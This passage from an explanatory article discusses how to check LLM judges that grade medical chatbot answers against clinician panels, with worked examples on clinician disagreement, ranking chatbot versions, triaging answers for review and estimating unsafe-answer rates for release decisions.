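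A majority vote can also overrule the clinician who is right. If one of three clinicians marks an answer as unsafe because ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, and the other two miss the interaction, the majority grade is wrong. It is better to discuss any answer that even one clinician considers dangerous, since the others can look up a specific danger.

Discussion has drawbacks too, because one confident or senior clinician may persuade the others, and the final grades don't show how uncertain the clinicians were. Williams and colleagues didn't record which scores changed after discussion, so we can't tell how far the agreed scores differ from the clinicians' first opinions. In the MRI study, the radiologists' average scores were 0.826 and 0.823 before they discussed their differences and 0.807 afterwards, which was slightly closer to the judge's average.

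Some disagreements have no correct resolution. Answer B tells the warfarin patient to take paracetamol but leaves out the signs of bleeding, which one clinician may consider incomplete and another may consider enough for a short reply. It makes sense to keep both grades and report the judge's results separately for answers on which clinicians agreed and answers on which they split. A judge that differs from the clinicians mainly on the split answers is much less worrying than one that differs on the clear ones. Splits aren't rare. On the 3,600 flashcard questions that went to two physicians first, their grades left 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15%) unsettled, and a tenth physician had to grade those questions too.

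Clinicians can also share a bias. In Rwanda, clinician graders had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating when an answer came from another clinician rather than a model. The clinicians' answers may have suited local conditions better, or the graders may have preferred a familiar style. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the truth. Testing this would require comparing both with a standard from outside the panel, such as a treatment guideline. That is easy for ibuprofen and warfarin, but guidelines don't cover every case, and many poorer countries lack a full set of their own.

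### What evidence each use needs

The same judge may be good enough for one purpose and not for another.

| Use | What the check has to show |
|---|---|
| Comparing versions of a chatbot | the judge ranks the versions as clinicians do |
| Choosing which answers clinicians read | it catches most unsafe answers without flagging too many good ones |
| Deciding whether to release a chatbot | the true rate of unsafe answers is below an agreed limit |

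#### Comparing versions

A judge that is always too strict can still rank two versions correctly. If a judge is too strict on some answers and too lenient on others, its errors may cancel out in the overall score. At the Mayo Clinic, the judge rated 71.1% of exchanges as properly handled and the physicians rated 72.2% that way, although they disagreed about 89 exchanges.

This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both versions. Suppose 15% of the old version's answers are faulty, and the judge catches 90% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It will flag 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 17.75% of the answers. Of the new version's answers, 20% are faulty, but they are written so fluently that the judge catches only 60% of the faulty ones. The judge will flag 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16% and rank the worse version first.

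Clinicians therefore need to grade answers from both versions, and grade again when the writing style changes noticeably. The check should also use the same format the judge will use, because the judges in the German audit by Pakull and colleagues agreed with the experts least on direct comparisons.

#### Choosing what clinicians read

When physicians read only the exchanges a judge flags, the share of faulty exchanges it catches and the amount left to read matter most. With the Mayo Clinic judge, physicians would read 372 of 1,285 exchanges (29%) and find 90% of the faulty ones. The judges in the study by DeLucia and colleagues would have saved them almost no reading.

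The errors a judge misses are among the answers it passed. The Mayo Clinic judge passed 913 exchanges, of which 35 were faulty, or about one in 26. Checking a regular random sample of passed answers can reveal these errors and show whether the judge is getting worse as patients ask about new things. The miss rate for very dangerous errors needs a separate test, with enough cases to give a useful upper bound.

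#### Deciding on release

A release decision needs an absolute figure, and the share of answers that a judge flags isn't one. If the judge's error rates are known, a formula can correct for them:

true share unsafe = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of a new chatbot's answers as unsafe, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The estimated share of unsafe answers is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1.2%. If the false-alarm rate is actually 4%, the estimate rises to 2.3%, and if it is 6%, the estimate falls to zero. When unsafe answers are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate substantially. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 good answers that clinicians have graded.

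Having clinicians read a random sample of the new chatbot's answers is cheaper. If they read 300 and find none unsafe, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe answers is below about 1%. Williams and colleagues paid each clinician $9.17 per answer. At that rate, having two clinicians read all 300 would cost about $5,500, though pay would be much higher in many countries. To show that fewer than one answer in a thousand is unsafe, they would have to read about 3,000 and find none unsafe.
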